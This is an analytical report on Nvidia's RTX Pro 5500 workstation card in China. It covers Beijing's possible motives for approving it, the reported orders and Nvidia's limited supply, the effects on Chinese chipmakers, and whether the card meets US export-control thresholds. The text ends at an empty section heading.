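If officials are admitting the card because of the shortage, they should keep allowing it for as long as the queues last. We would then expect generous approvals in early 2027 and tighter ones as Huawei's output grows. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the Ascend 960PR in the third. Launch dates don't show how many chips Huawei will be able to sell, so the length of the queues would be a better guide to a change in policy.

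### Would an inference card spare Chinese training chips?

The RTX Pro 5500 is weakest at large-scale training, the work on which Huawei has concentrated. Huawei's individual chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so it links large numbers of them into systems such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it presented in September, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reported. The workstation card has no comparable link, so a company couldn't easily use many of them in place of a large Huawei training system, though it could use them to run a chatbot or generate video. Officials might therefore have expected the card to ease the shortage in inference without taking training business from Huawei.

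Some Chinese-language coverage drew the same distinction. 香港商報's *AI晶片及GPU股下跌 傳内地批准科企採購英偉達先進晶片* (2026), from a pro-Beijing Hong Kong newspaper, described the card as mainly for inference, simulation and image processing, not as a data-centre accelerator. That description could let MIIT approve the card without appearing to reverse the government's guidance on data-centre chips. The distinction didn't help the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, though.

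The main problem with this explanation is that Beijing's reported policy on the H200 was almost the opposite. In July officials favoured Chinese processors for inference, which made sense as a way to protect domestic chipmakers. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR specifically for inference. The "PR" stands for "prefill", the stage in which a model reads the user's request, and "recommendation", the choice of which videos or products to show someone. The RTX Pro 5500 costs about as much as the Ascend and does similar work. An official concerned only with Huawei's sales would rather admit H200s than these cards.

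The explanation is more plausible if Huawei has already sold every inference chip it can make. Reserving the inference market for Chinese products would then protect nobody, and companies would go without chips. But in that case the shortage would explain the decision, and the card's weakness at training would only make admitting it easier.

The companies' reported success in training small models on linked desktop cards does little to weaken this explanation, because small models were never the main market for Huawei's large systems. But it does make the explanation testable. If officials let the card in because it was unsuited to training, they should restrict approvals to inference, or at least object when companies build large training clusters from it. MIIT already asked what the cards were for, so it has the information it would need to do this. If ministries approve orders from companies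 that openly plan to train models on the cards, they probably had other reasons for admitting them.

### Was the approval meant for Washington?

The timing suggests a diplomatic motive. Xi Jinping, China's president, visited the United States in September, and the report on MIIT's signal appeared on the 27th. The next day, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to work with the US to carry out the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to a headline listed in 香港商報's *【A股收評】雙創指數均跌超4% 全市場超4500隻個股下跌* (2026). Buying from Nvidia, one of the most visible American companies, would be a clear way to show goodwill after the visit.

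| 2026 | Contacts between the leaders | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trump's visit to China planned for April | Chinese ministries approve more than 400,000 H200s in principle |
| May | Trump meets Xi in Beijing | Nvidia has still delivered no H200s |
| July and August | Between the two visits | Officials signal permission, and the first 20,000 H200s arrive |
| September | Xi visits the US | MIIT reportedly signals approval of the RTX Pro 5500 |
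| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The US restricts Chinese use of overseas data centres, and Nvidia stops shipping the H200 |

Permission followed the diplomatic calendar more closely than deliveries did. The encouraging news came in January and September, close to planned or actual visits. But the May summit, the most obvious occasion for a gesture, produced no known deliveries, even though Jensen Huang was in Beijing. The first sizeable deliveries arrived in the summer, when neither leader was visiting the other. If diplomacy mattered, it probably affected what officials told companies more than what they let through customs.

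Trump's visit to Beijing in May can't have directly prompted the approval, because the RTX Pro 5500 did not exist as a product then. The approval would also be an odd gift to Washington. Howard Lutnick had complained that Beijing was blocking the H200, and the US government would have collected a tariff on every H200 sold. It collects no such tariff on the RTX Pro 5500. MIIT also told Chinese companies privately, so American officials would learn of the approval only if someone told a reporter. Nothing suggests that the leak was deliberate.

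The US trade representative said that the leaders' talks did not cover chip controls. This makes a bargain between the two governments less likely, but Beijing could still have made a gesture on its own. It is also unclear whether "chip controls" included China's restrictions on imports or only American restrictions on exports. Both governments also had reasons to deny that they had traded anything for chips. Critics of the sales in Washington would have attacked such a deal, and it would have undermined China's message of self-reliance.

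If Beijing approved the card as a favour to Washington, it could have withdrawn approval in November, when the US cut Chinese companies off from much of their overseas computing power. We know of no report that it did. This is only partial evidence against the favour explanation, because Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* (2026) described Beijing as apparently betting that Xi's rapport with Trump would help it through the dispute. A government with that strategy would have kept a friendly gesture in place. The favour explanation would look much stronger if relations broke down and officials then told companies to cancel their orders while the chip shortage continued.

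### Would case-by-case approval keep imports under control?

Beijing can let companies buy an Nvidia product now without committing to allow later purchases. Officials who approve each purchase individually can choose the buyers, limit the quantities and stop when Chinese chips become available. MIIT asked about quantities and uses, as we would expect if it were preparing to do this, and the NDRC was reportedly already handling H200 orders that way.

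TechRepublic called Beijing's treatment of the H200 "managed dependency", meaning that officials let in just enough chips to stop Chinese AI companies falling too far behind American ones and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. The deliveries of about 10,000 H200s per company support this reading. Companies of such different sizes would not all need the same number of chips, so officials seem to have been rationing them rather than matching supply to demand. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, connected the July plan with the balance between American leverage over exports and Beijing's effort to depend less on foreign chips.

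Officials could also require companies to buy Chinese chips in return for permission to import Nvidia's. The cap they considered for the H200 in December 2025 was a version of this requirement. We know of no document or press report showing such a condition for the RTX Pro 5500.

A strict condition would also be hard to meet. If companies had to buy one Chinese chip for every Nvidia card, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would need three million Chinese chips to import three million cards. That is nearly twice the maximum Huawei planned to make in 2026. If they could obtain half of that maximum, they could import only 800,000 cards. The rule would allow them fewer Nvidia cards when Chinese chips were scarcest, which would make the shortage worse. Beijing could avoid this by accepting orders as proof of purchase, even if Huawei delivered the chips a year later. That would guarantee customers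 for Huawei's future production and let Chinese companies use the Nvidia cards in the meantime.

Control over imports explains how officials might admit the card, but it is a weaker explanation of why they would want to. They had the same powers in January 2026, when customs was turning the H200 away, and in September 2025, when the CAC told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. Something else must have persuaded them to allow this card, most likely the shortage. Being able to stop the imports later would have made the decision less risky.

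Chinese regulators' control is also less complete than the list of approving agencies suggests. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips restricted by the US have ended up in China. For comparison, the three million cards in the October orders would draw 1.8 gigawatts at full power. If the estimate is roughly right, regulators may not know where all of those chips are. Workstation cards are easier to trade than servers, because distributors sell them in small lots to many kinds of business. Weimob, for example, plans to buy 5,000 of the cards and is not one of the technology giants that officials call to meetings.

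Beijing might admit the card partly to see what companies are buying. A company that can buy legally has less need of smugglers, and it has to report its purchases to MIIT. Officials would learn how much computing power each company has, which they would need to know to decide when domestic chips could replace Nvidia's.

If control was central to the decision, approvals should come in batches, for named companies and stated uses, and total well below what the companies ordered. An open-ended approval for any buyer would count against this explanation, as would a batch that closely matched the orders. The second may be hard to see, because if Nvidia can deliver only a small fraction of the cards ordered in 2027, the market would look rationed even if Beijing approved every order.

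### How much could the card hurt Chinese chipmakers?

The RTX Pro 5500 and the Ascend 950PR cost about the same. If both were in stock, many buyers would probably choose Nvidia's, because moving a working program to another company's chip takes time.

Huawei reportedly can't keep up with demand for its Ascend chips, which limits the harm of admitting the Nvidia card for now. A company that buys the card is unlikely to leave an Ascend chip unsold. The harm to Huawei would come later, when its production catches up, because companies that have just filled their data centres with Nvidia cards and adapted their programs to them will have less reason to switch. Nvidia expects commercial deliveries to begin in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter Huawei plans to launch the 960DT.

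Smaller chip designers could suffer sooner. Some of their customers presumably buy from them because they can't get enough chips from Huawei or Nvidia, and a million more Nvidia cards would give those customers an alternative. Moore Threads seems particularly exposed because it designs graphics cards as well as AI chips, so it competes with the RTX Pro 5500 more directly than most Chinese companies.

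Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expected American pressure on Nvidia to have the opposite effect and speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is state-run and has long promoted self-reliance, so its choice of experts isn't surprising. But companies that doubt Nvidia will be allowed to continue supplying them have a good commercial reason to keep buying from Huawei. By December, the three largest buyers were reportedly moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips.

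#### The share prices on 28 September

Shares in several Chinese chip companies fell sharply on the first trading day after the report, including the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, as well as Moore Threads and Cambricon. 香港商報 covered the falls in Hong Kong-listed AI chip companies in the same article as the RTX Pro 5500 news, suggesting a link between the two. Its figures are mid-afternoon prices. The other figures in the table, from 金融界's *A股收评：创业板指跌4.53%、科创50跌4.06%* (2026), are from the mainland close.

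| Shares | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI processors | −10.3% |
| Biren | AI processors | −8.2% |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | −6.3% |
| Innoscience | Power chips | −4.7% |
| Montage Technology | Chips that connect memory to processors | −3.7% |
| Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC | Optical parts for data centres | More than −7% each |
| STAR 50 index | Technology companies in Shanghai | −4.1% |
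| ChiNext index | Growth companies in Shenzhen | −4.5% |

The two AI processor companies fell 4 to 6 percentage points more than the STAR 50. The Nvidia report could plausibly explain at most that difference, and its effect was probably smaller. The makers of optical parts fell about as much as Biren, although they don't compete with Nvidia and sell much of their output to foreign data centres. Iluvatar's shares had also fallen on the previous trading day, before the report came out.

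The card is an especially weak explanation for SMIC's fall. If SMIC's factories were nearly full, as Ho said they were in November, the company would have lost few orders to imported Nvidia cards.

More than 4,500 mainland shares fell that day. In *周一，A股为何意外破位下跌？*, 赵 (2026) listed analysts' explanations for the drop in large technology shares: selling before the National Day holiday, falls in other Asian markets and American share futures, quarter-end adjustments by funds, and fears that US lawmakers would ban Chinese optical parts. The list did not include the RTX Pro 5500. 金融界 added that investors were taking profits after good news about China-US relations. If so, Xi's visit may have contributed to the fall by giving investors a reason to sell, whatever they thought about Nvidia.

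A month later, Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese processor designer, reported strong growth in revenue and profit, yet Chinese AI chip shares were falling again. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, linked the decline to a broader sell-off in technology shares and doubts about the returns on AI investment. The companies earned those profits before any RTX Pro 5500 had reached a Chinese customer. Their results for the first half of 2027 will be the first that could show whether the card is taking business from them.

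## How many cards were ordered, and how many can Nvidia supply?

By early December 2026, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than ten million RTX Pro 5500 cards. One of the largest buyers projected that deliveries could reach 700,000 by the end of 2027. Both numbers are unofficial and, like most figures for the card, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, Reuters or Bloomberg.

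Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's 4 November report, and 정 summarises The Information's 2 December report. The table lists what customers asked for separately from what Nvidia might make or deliver.

| Date of report | Outlet | Ordered by Chinese customers | Production or supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | The Information | No total | 500,000 cards a quarter to China, from late December |
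| 20 October | Reuters | More than 3 million by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent; more than 6 million in all | At most 3 million made worldwide in 2027; partners might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested |
| 4 November | Bloomberg | About 6 million | About 1 per cent over four months; perhaps 700,000 by the end of 2027 |
| 2 December | The Information | More than 10 million | 6 million made over one to two years |

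### Do the numbers agree?

The dollar values mostly match the card counts. Three million cards at $11,400 each cost $34.2 billion. Reuters put the three companies' orders at more than $35 billion, which would buy at least 3.07 million cards at that price. Six million cards would cost $68.4 billion, close to Bloomberg's $70 billion. The $66 billion in 정's article is the value of the six million cards Nvidia plans to make, at $11,000 each, not another estimate of the orders. At that price, ten million cards would cost $110 billion.

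We know of no report that customers have paid any of this. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that Chinese firms had reportedly "spent" $35 billion and that the amount had since risen to $70 billion. Reuters had already given both totals on 20 October, with three million cards for the three giants and six million for all Chinese customers, so total orders had hardly changed by 4 November.

The two totals also mean that other Chinese customers had ordered about as many cards as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent combined. Few of those customers are publicly known. Some may be distributors ordering for companies that also placed orders elsewhere, in which case the total includes some demand twice.

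Orders then rose by about four million in a month, unless The Information's sources counted them differently from other sources. There is no public breakdown of the ten million.

The 1 per cent and 5 to 10 per cent figures probably cover different periods. One per cent of six million is 60,000 cards, which Bloomberg's sources expected over about four months. Reuters' source gave no period for the higher range, but 5 to 10 per cent is 300,000 to 600,000 cards, a plausible number for a whole year. The buyer's projection of 700,000 is a little above that range. It probably covers all of China, not just that buyer. Radar Digital doesn't say so outright, but it compares the number with the six million cards ordered by everyone, and a single company that had ordered a million cards could hardly expect 700,000 when Nvidia was telling its partners to expect a tenth at most.

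The September figure conflicts with the later ones. At 500,000 cards a quarter, Nvidia would ship about two million to China by the end of 2027, nearly three times the buyer's projection. More than 300,000 would arrive by the end of February, whereas Bloomberg's sources expected tens of thousands by then. Nvidia may have cut its plans during the autumn, or The Information's sources may have described a target. The later figures are better evidence because they were reported closer to the delivery dates and two news organisations separately reported similar amounts.

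The production figures are compatible only if Nvidia takes the full two years to make six million cards, or three million a year. Even three million is hard to reconcile with the small allocations. If Chinese customers received 600,000 cards in 2027, Nvidia would have 2.4 million left for the rest of the world, where customers can buy the faster RTX Pro 6000 and seem unlikely to want so many of the weaker card. Perhaps three million is the most Nvidia could make if it gave the card priority, and it plans to make far fewer. Or the 5 to 10 per cent may apply only to the first allocations, and Chinese buyers could receive many more cards later in the year.

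The best-supported estimate for now is that 300,000 to 700,000 cards will reach China by the end of 2027, assuming Beijing lets them all in and the US does not restrict the card.

### When will the cards arrive?

The reports agree more closely on timing than on quantity. The Information expected shipments from late December. Stan, summarising Reuters, said samples would arrive in December and commercial deliveries would start in the first quarter of 2027. Bloomberg's sources expected thousands of cards by December and tens of thousands in February. Thousands would be a lot of samples, so Bloomberg's December figure may include a first commercial batch.

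We know of no report by 5 December that the samples had reached customers or passed through Chinese customs. The training tests that Liu reported on 2 December don't show whether they had, because it is unclear which cards the companies used.

Nvidia would have delivered about 60,000 cards to China by the end of February. To reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, it would then have to send roughly 64,000 a month, about as many as in the whole of the first four months. Even at that rate, a quarter's deliveries would come to about 190,000, well short of the 500,000 in the September report.

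### Why can't Nvidia make more?

TSMC manufactures the processors Nvidia designs, so Nvidia's products have to share the factory capacity it has booked there. Two of Reuters' sources expected that, from 2027, Nvidia would give much of that capacity to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. TSMC declined to comment.

Nvidia has a strong financial reason to favour data-centre chips over workstation cards. TSMC makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a standard wafer holds about 70 processors of the size used in the RTX Pro 5500. If every one worked, Nvidia could sell the cards for about $800,000. The H200's processor is slightly larger, so about 63 fit on a wafer, but at $27,000 each they would bring in $1.7 million. This comparison leaves out finishing costs, which are higher for data-centre chips because they need HBM. Still, when Nvidia can sell every data-centre chip it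 makes, using a wafer for workstation cards probably reduces its revenue.

TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre process and Rubin on a newer 3-nanometre one, so Rubin and the RTX Pro 5500 don't compete directly for all the same machines. But TSMC can convert some older production lines to the newer process, which leaves less capacity for Blackwell. The RTX Pro 5500 uses GDDR7 memory, so it also avoids the bottleneck in the special packaging that data-centre chips need to connect the processor to its HBM.

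Nvidia also uses the RTX Pro 5500's processor in its RTX 5090 gaming card. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, so Nvidia would earn far more by putting the processor in an RTX Pro 5500. If processors were the only limit, Nvidia could supply more RTX Pro 5500s to China by making fewer gaming cards.

Nvidia would need much more memory if it switched from gaming cards to workstation cards. Each RTX Pro 5500 carries 28 memory chips of 3 GB, while an RTX 5090 has 16 chips of 2 GB. Three million RTX Pro 5500s would take 84 million chips, and ten million would take 280 million. Memory makers were already struggling to meet demand in 2026, partly because they were using so much of their capacity to make HBM. None of Reuters' sources is known to have blamed memory for the shortage of this card, but a lack of memory would quickly limit such a switch.

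Weak demand and the CAC's instruction to cancel orders hurt sales of the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, so Nvidia may also have decided not to depend too heavily on Chinese orders. Processors take months to make, so Nvidia has to commit to most of its production before it knows whether Beijing or Washington will stop the sale. If either does, Nvidia could have to sell cards elsewhere at a discount.

Delivering 700,000 cards would bring Nvidia about $8 billion over roughly a year, a modest sum next to the $130 billion of revenue it forecast in November for a single quarter. Filling all ten million orders would bring in far more, but it would take more than three years at the production rate Reuters reported, even if every card went to China.

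### Do the companies really want ten million cards?

Probably not. When a supplier rations a product, its customers have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Buyers who expect a shortage may order more than they need, which supply-chain researchers call shortage gaming. Suppose Nvidia has 600,000 cards, Chinese companies need 1.2 million, and Nvidia divides the cards in proportion to orders. A company that needs 100,000 cards and orders 100,000 will receive 50,000. If it orders 200,000 and the others order only what they need, it will get nearly all the cards it needs. But if every company doubles its order, the total rises to 2.4 million and the company again receives 50,000, now a quarter of its order. A company that expects to receive a quarter of its next order will ask for four times what it needs, so total orders keep rising even though supply and need have not changed.

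A company that wanted 50,000 cards and heard that Nvidia would supply only 5 to 10 per cent of each order would have to request between 500,000 and a million to get them. The jump to ten million orders came in the weeks after reports of those small allocations, as we would expect if companies were inflating their requests, but the timing doesn't prove that they were. Nvidia might allocate cards according to past purchases or its own view of what each customer needs, in which case a bigger order would gain the customer little. Ordering ten times too many cards would also be reckless if companies had to pay a large deposit or couldn't cancel, though no such terms are publicly known.

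Tencent's budget is the best check on the orders. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, one source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $4.3 billion, or enough for 375,000 RTX Pro 5500s if Tencent bought nothing else from Nvidia. If the three giants' October orders were similar in size, Tencent ordered about a million cards, costing $11.4 billion, which is far more than it planned to spend in 2027. But Tencent's share of the orders may have been much smaller, its budget may have been well above the minimum, and the orders may cover more than one year.

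Past purchases also make ten million look too high. The Tom's Hardware headline *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* gives a tenth of that number for chips that met US export rules. The RTX Pro 5500 is weaker than a data-centre chip, so companies would need more of them for the same work, though probably not ten times as many.

Chinese companies have rushed to order from Nvidia before when they feared losing access. In the first quarter of 2025 they ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20 chips, according to a report by The Information cited in the South China Morning Post. Companies that ordered early had the best chance of receiving their chips before the US halted sales that April. Buyers probably learned from this to order early and in large quantities, even when they weren't sure they would need all the chips.

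Some of the increase in orders probably reflects real need, though, because renting Nvidia's best chips abroad became much harder in November. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, banned data-centre chips of the Blackwell generation, had surged to $2.8 million. A week later, the US government brought in its own restrictions on overseas data centres. A company that loses rented chips needs to replace them, and the RTX Pro 5500 is one of the few Nvidia products it can still hope to buy. High black-market prices are better evidence of need than orders are, because buyers actually pay those prices, while a company might be able to cancel an order.

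### How much computing power would the cards add?

Analysts often measure computing power in H100 equivalents. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 80 GB of memory, which it reads at 3,350 GB/s. The RTX Pro 5500 performs an estimated 640 to 900 trillion operations per second, or 32 to 45 per cent of the H100's rate. It has 42 per cent of the H100's memory bandwidth and 105 per cent of its memory.

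| RTX Pro 5500 cards | What the number represents | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth | H100s by memory size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 per cent of six million orders | 19,000–27,000 | 25,000 | 63,000 |
| 500,000 | One quarter's shipments under the September plan | 160,000–230,000 | 210,000 | 525,000 |
| 3 million | The most Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027 | 970,000–1.4 million | 1.25 million | 3.2 million |

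Which column applies depends on what a company does with the cards. Arithmetic matters most for reading requests and generating video, while bandwidth matters most for writing answers. A company that keeps many small models ready for occasional use could get nearly as much from 60,000 of these cards as from 60,000 H100s, although each answer would take longer.

The arithmetic column may understate the card's value, because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H100 can't. If a model works well enough at that precision, the RTX Pro 5500 could reach 65 to 90 per cent of the H100's speed on work limited by arithmetic. All three columns overstate the card's value for training large models, because they leave out its slow link to other cards.

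The columns also leave out electricity. Three million cards would add the memory bandwidth of 1.25 million H100s but use as much power as 2.6 million H100s.

The early deliveries would make little difference to China's total. By bandwidth, 60,000 cards are equivalent to about 17,500 H200s, slightly fewer than the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. The 700,000 cards that one buyer projected for the end of 2027 would be equivalent to about 290,000 H100s, about a tenth of what the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to be able to rent abroad by then. Many companies were renting chips abroad for training, where the cards would be a poor substitute.

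### A smaller buyer

Weimob's plan to buy 5,000 cards is the best-documented order, because the company disclosed it to a stock exchange. The order is much smaller than those of the technology giants, but it equals about 8 per cent of the 60,000 cards that all Chinese customers might receive in the first few months. If Weimob received 5 to 10 per cent of its order, the share Reuters' source described, it would get 250 to 500 cards. That would be enough for 31 to 62 eight-card servers, compared with 625 for the full order.

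Weimob may do better than that. It is buying from two suppliers, and Nvidia may already have promised them cards. The contracts could also allow deliveries over a long period. According to The News International, Weimob said that the results would depend on chip supply, delivery times, how the installation goes and market demand, and that it would consider expanding the cluster later. Together, the 5,000 cards would have the memory bandwidth of about 2,100 H100s, a useful amount for a company that makes marketing videos.

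Weimob's order also suggests that other medium-sized companies account for part of the three million or more cards ordered outside the three giants. But it would take 600 orders of Weimob's size to reach three million, so there must be some much larger buyers, many distributors, or a lot of double counting.

### Are the big companies turning to Chinese chips?

On 2 December, the day The Information reported more than ten million orders, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter. The companies did not respond to requests for comment.

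Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. If it lost access to Nvidia altogether, most of the spending would go to domestic suppliers. It might buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it has invested in, but Huawei would probably remain its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba planned to spend more on chips from its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself. ByteDance also planned to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

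They may still want just as many RTX Pro 5500s. The budgets include rented computing power, and the companies have to spend the money set aside for foreign data centres that they can no longer use on something else. If Tencent had ordered a million cards and received 5 to 10 per cent of them, it would pay about 4 to 8 billion yuan. It could move half of a 30-billion-yuan budget to Chinese chips and still afford every card that Nvidia delivered.

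The other half, 15 billion yuan, may be harder to spend. Huawei's Ascend 950PR reportedly costs about 86,000 yuan, so the money would buy around 174,000 of them. One customer would then be taking more than a tenth of the most Huawei planned to make in 2026. Reuters' sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand. Companies that design their own chips also need a factory to make them, and AsiaOne reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the US tightened its rules. TSMC was generally steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. More of these designers will have to turn to SMIC, which already has trouble expanding its output.

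Some of the money may therefore go unspent. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one said Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027. A lower budget could reflect limited supply as much as a lack of interest, since Nvidia's cards are rationed and Chinese chips are scarce.

By 2 December, the three companies had not decided how much to move. According to Reuters' sources, they were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce its new restrictions.

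## Does US law allow the sales, and could that change?

US law probably allows the sales, but no American official is known to have confirmed this, and Nvidia has not published the one figure that would settle it. In October, Tom's Hardware called the RTX Pro 5500 fully compliant with US restrictions. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, relaying Reuters, described it as among the most powerful Nvidia products Chinese buyers can legally get, but neither article cites BIS.

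American exporters normally classify their own products. They compare a product's specifications with the government's control list and ship it if no licence is required. They can ask BIS for a formal ruling, but BIS doesn't publish those. Nvidia may have such a ruling, or only its lawyers' opinion. The description "export-compliant" therefore seems to be Nvidia's own judgment, repeated by customers and reporters.

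### How does BIS measure a chip?

The thresholds for AI chips date from October 2023 and are in entry 3A090 of the control list. Coverage of later rules mentions no change to them.

The main measure is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the result is roughly the same for either. For example, Nvidia rates a smaller relative of the RTX Pro 5500, the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition, at 811 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 406 trillion 16-bit ones, which gives totals of 6,488 and 6,496.

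BIS doesn't count the speed gained by skipping zeros, which doubles the speeds Nvidia advertises for this family of cards. The figures for the RTX PRO 4500 appear to include this doubling. If they do, the card's total processing performance is about 3,240.

The second measure is performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could avoid the limit by selling several small chips that together matched the performance of a large one.

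A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more is on the list whatever it is for. Below 4,800, the list covers only chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, and for them the limits are much tighter:

- From 2,400 up to 4,800, a data-centre chip is on the list if its density is 1.6 or more.
- From 1,600 up to 2,400, it is on the list if its density is 3.2 or more.

The table applies these thresholds to several Nvidia chips. The RTX Pro 5500 appears twice because its speed is unknown. The densities are based on an assumed area of about 750 square millimetres for the GB202, the processor in the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500.

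| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Sold for data centres? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Yes | No, but BIS required a licence by letter |
| RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition | 3,240 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | No | Yes |
| RTX 5090D, the Chinese version | 4,750 | 6.3 | No | No |
| RTX Pro 5500, if as fast as the RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Sold as a workstation card | Yes |
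| RTX Pro 5500, if slowed like the RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | Sold as a workstation card | No |

The list includes the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition but not the faster RTX 5090D, because Nvidia sells the 4500 for servers.

### Does the RTX Pro 5500 pass?

To stay below 4,800, the card must do fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the card is exempt, even the lower of the two earlier estimates, 640 trillion, is slightly too high.

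Nvidia has published the RTX Pro 5500's number of arithmetic units, memory and power consumption, but not its speed for AI work. It rates the RTX Pro 6000 at 4,000 trillion operations a second, using 4-bit numbers and a shortcut for zeros. That corresponds to a total processing performance of 8,000. According to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, the RTX Pro 6000 has 188 working blocks of arithmetic units and the RTX Pro 5500 has 170. At the same speed per block, the RTX Pro 5500 would reach about 7,200. Scaling up from the RTX Pro 4500 instead gives about 6,700, the same as the RTX 5090. Both estimates put the card at least 40 per cent over the limit, unless Nvidia has slowed it.

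The RTX 5090, which has the same processor and the same 170 blocks as the RTX Pro 5500, is restricted for China for this reason. Nvidia could have made the RTX Pro 5500 exempt by slowing its AI calculations without removing any arithmetic units. It did this with the RTX 5090D, bringing that card's total processing performance to 1 per cent below the threshold. The RTX Pro 6000D probably had a similar limit. Its 156 blocks would give it a total processing performance of about 6,600 at the RTX Pro 6000's speed, yet Nvidia shipped it to China in 2025 without a licence.

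Press reports conflict on the speed of the RTX Pro 5500, which neither outlet cited here tested. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* says it performs comparably to the RTX 5090, while Free Press Journal says it performs like the cut-down RTX 6000D. The RTX 5090 comparison follows from the number of arithmetic units, which doesn't show whether the card's speed is limited. The RTX 6000D comparison fits an exempt card better, but it may be based on memory, which is the same size and reportedly the same speed in the Pro 5500 and the 6000D.

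The card's memory bandwidth is the best evidence that Nvidia designed it around American rules. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with fast memory or fast links. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the letter set a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. The RTX Pro 5500's bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s. Also in August 2025, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version whose memory bandwidth was cut from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s. Since Nvidia kept the RTX Pro 5500 within 2 GB/s of the memory limit, it presumably checked the limit on links too.

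The card's name fits less well with the idea that Nvidia slowed it for China. Nvidia has usually marked its slowed Chinese versions with a "D", but the RTX Pro 5500 has the same name everywhere, and TechRadar found an American reseller listing it at $17,999. Either American customers are also getting a slowed card, or Nvidia is selling two versions under one name. Anyone who receives one of the December samples could find out in a few minutes by timing a large matrix multiplication.

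If the card is over 4,800, Nvidia would still have one way to sell it without a licence. For cards that aren't meant for data centres, an exporter can notify BIS 25 days in advance and ship them if BIS doesn't object. Nvidia made slower gaming cards for China instead of relying on this option, so it evidently doesn't consider it dependable, especially for millions of cards.

### Does it matter that the cards will go into servers?

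A card's classification depends on what its maker designed and marketed it for, so a buyer does not change the classification by putting a workstation card in a server. Otherwise, a gaming card would need a licence whenever someone used it to build a small server.

But the exemption covers only chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and Nvidia's position on both conditions could be challenged. The card's rack mounting, optional liquid cooling and ability to be split in two suit a server room better than a desk. However, Nvidia calls the card a "Workstation Edition" and supplies it with professional graphics drivers. It uses "data center GPU" for some close relatives, including the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, so it does distinguish between the two kinds of product.

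Marketing is the weaker point. Nvidia has discussed allocations with companies that want millions of cards for chatbots and video generators. No public evidence shows what its sales staff said, but if they pitched the card to ByteDance as a way to run AI in data centres, BIS could reasonably call that marketing it for data centres.

If the RTX Pro 5500 were classed as a data-centre card, Nvidia would have to halve its speed or apply for licences. On a chip the size of the GB202, a total processing performance of 2,400 gives a density of exactly 3.2, so a data-centre card with this processor stays off the list only if its performance is below 2,400. The RTX Pro 5500 is now just under 4,800.

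A separate rule on supercomputers also requires an exporter to get a licence to send even unlisted chips to China if it knows they are for a system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, the space of about 400 server racks. An RTX 5090 does about 105 trillion such operations per second, and the limit on the Chinese version did not affect that speed. If the RTX Pro 5500 runs at the same speed, roughly 1,900 cards would reach the threshold.

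Two thousand cards linked to train a model might count as one system, but the same number in separate servers, each answering its own users, probably would not. The tests that Liu reported on 2 December, in which companies trained models on large numbers of linked desktop chips, are therefore awkward for Nvidia, because an exporter that knows of such plans faces more legal risk than one that knows only of chatbots. BIS is not known to have applied the rule to cards like these.

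### What did the November rule change?

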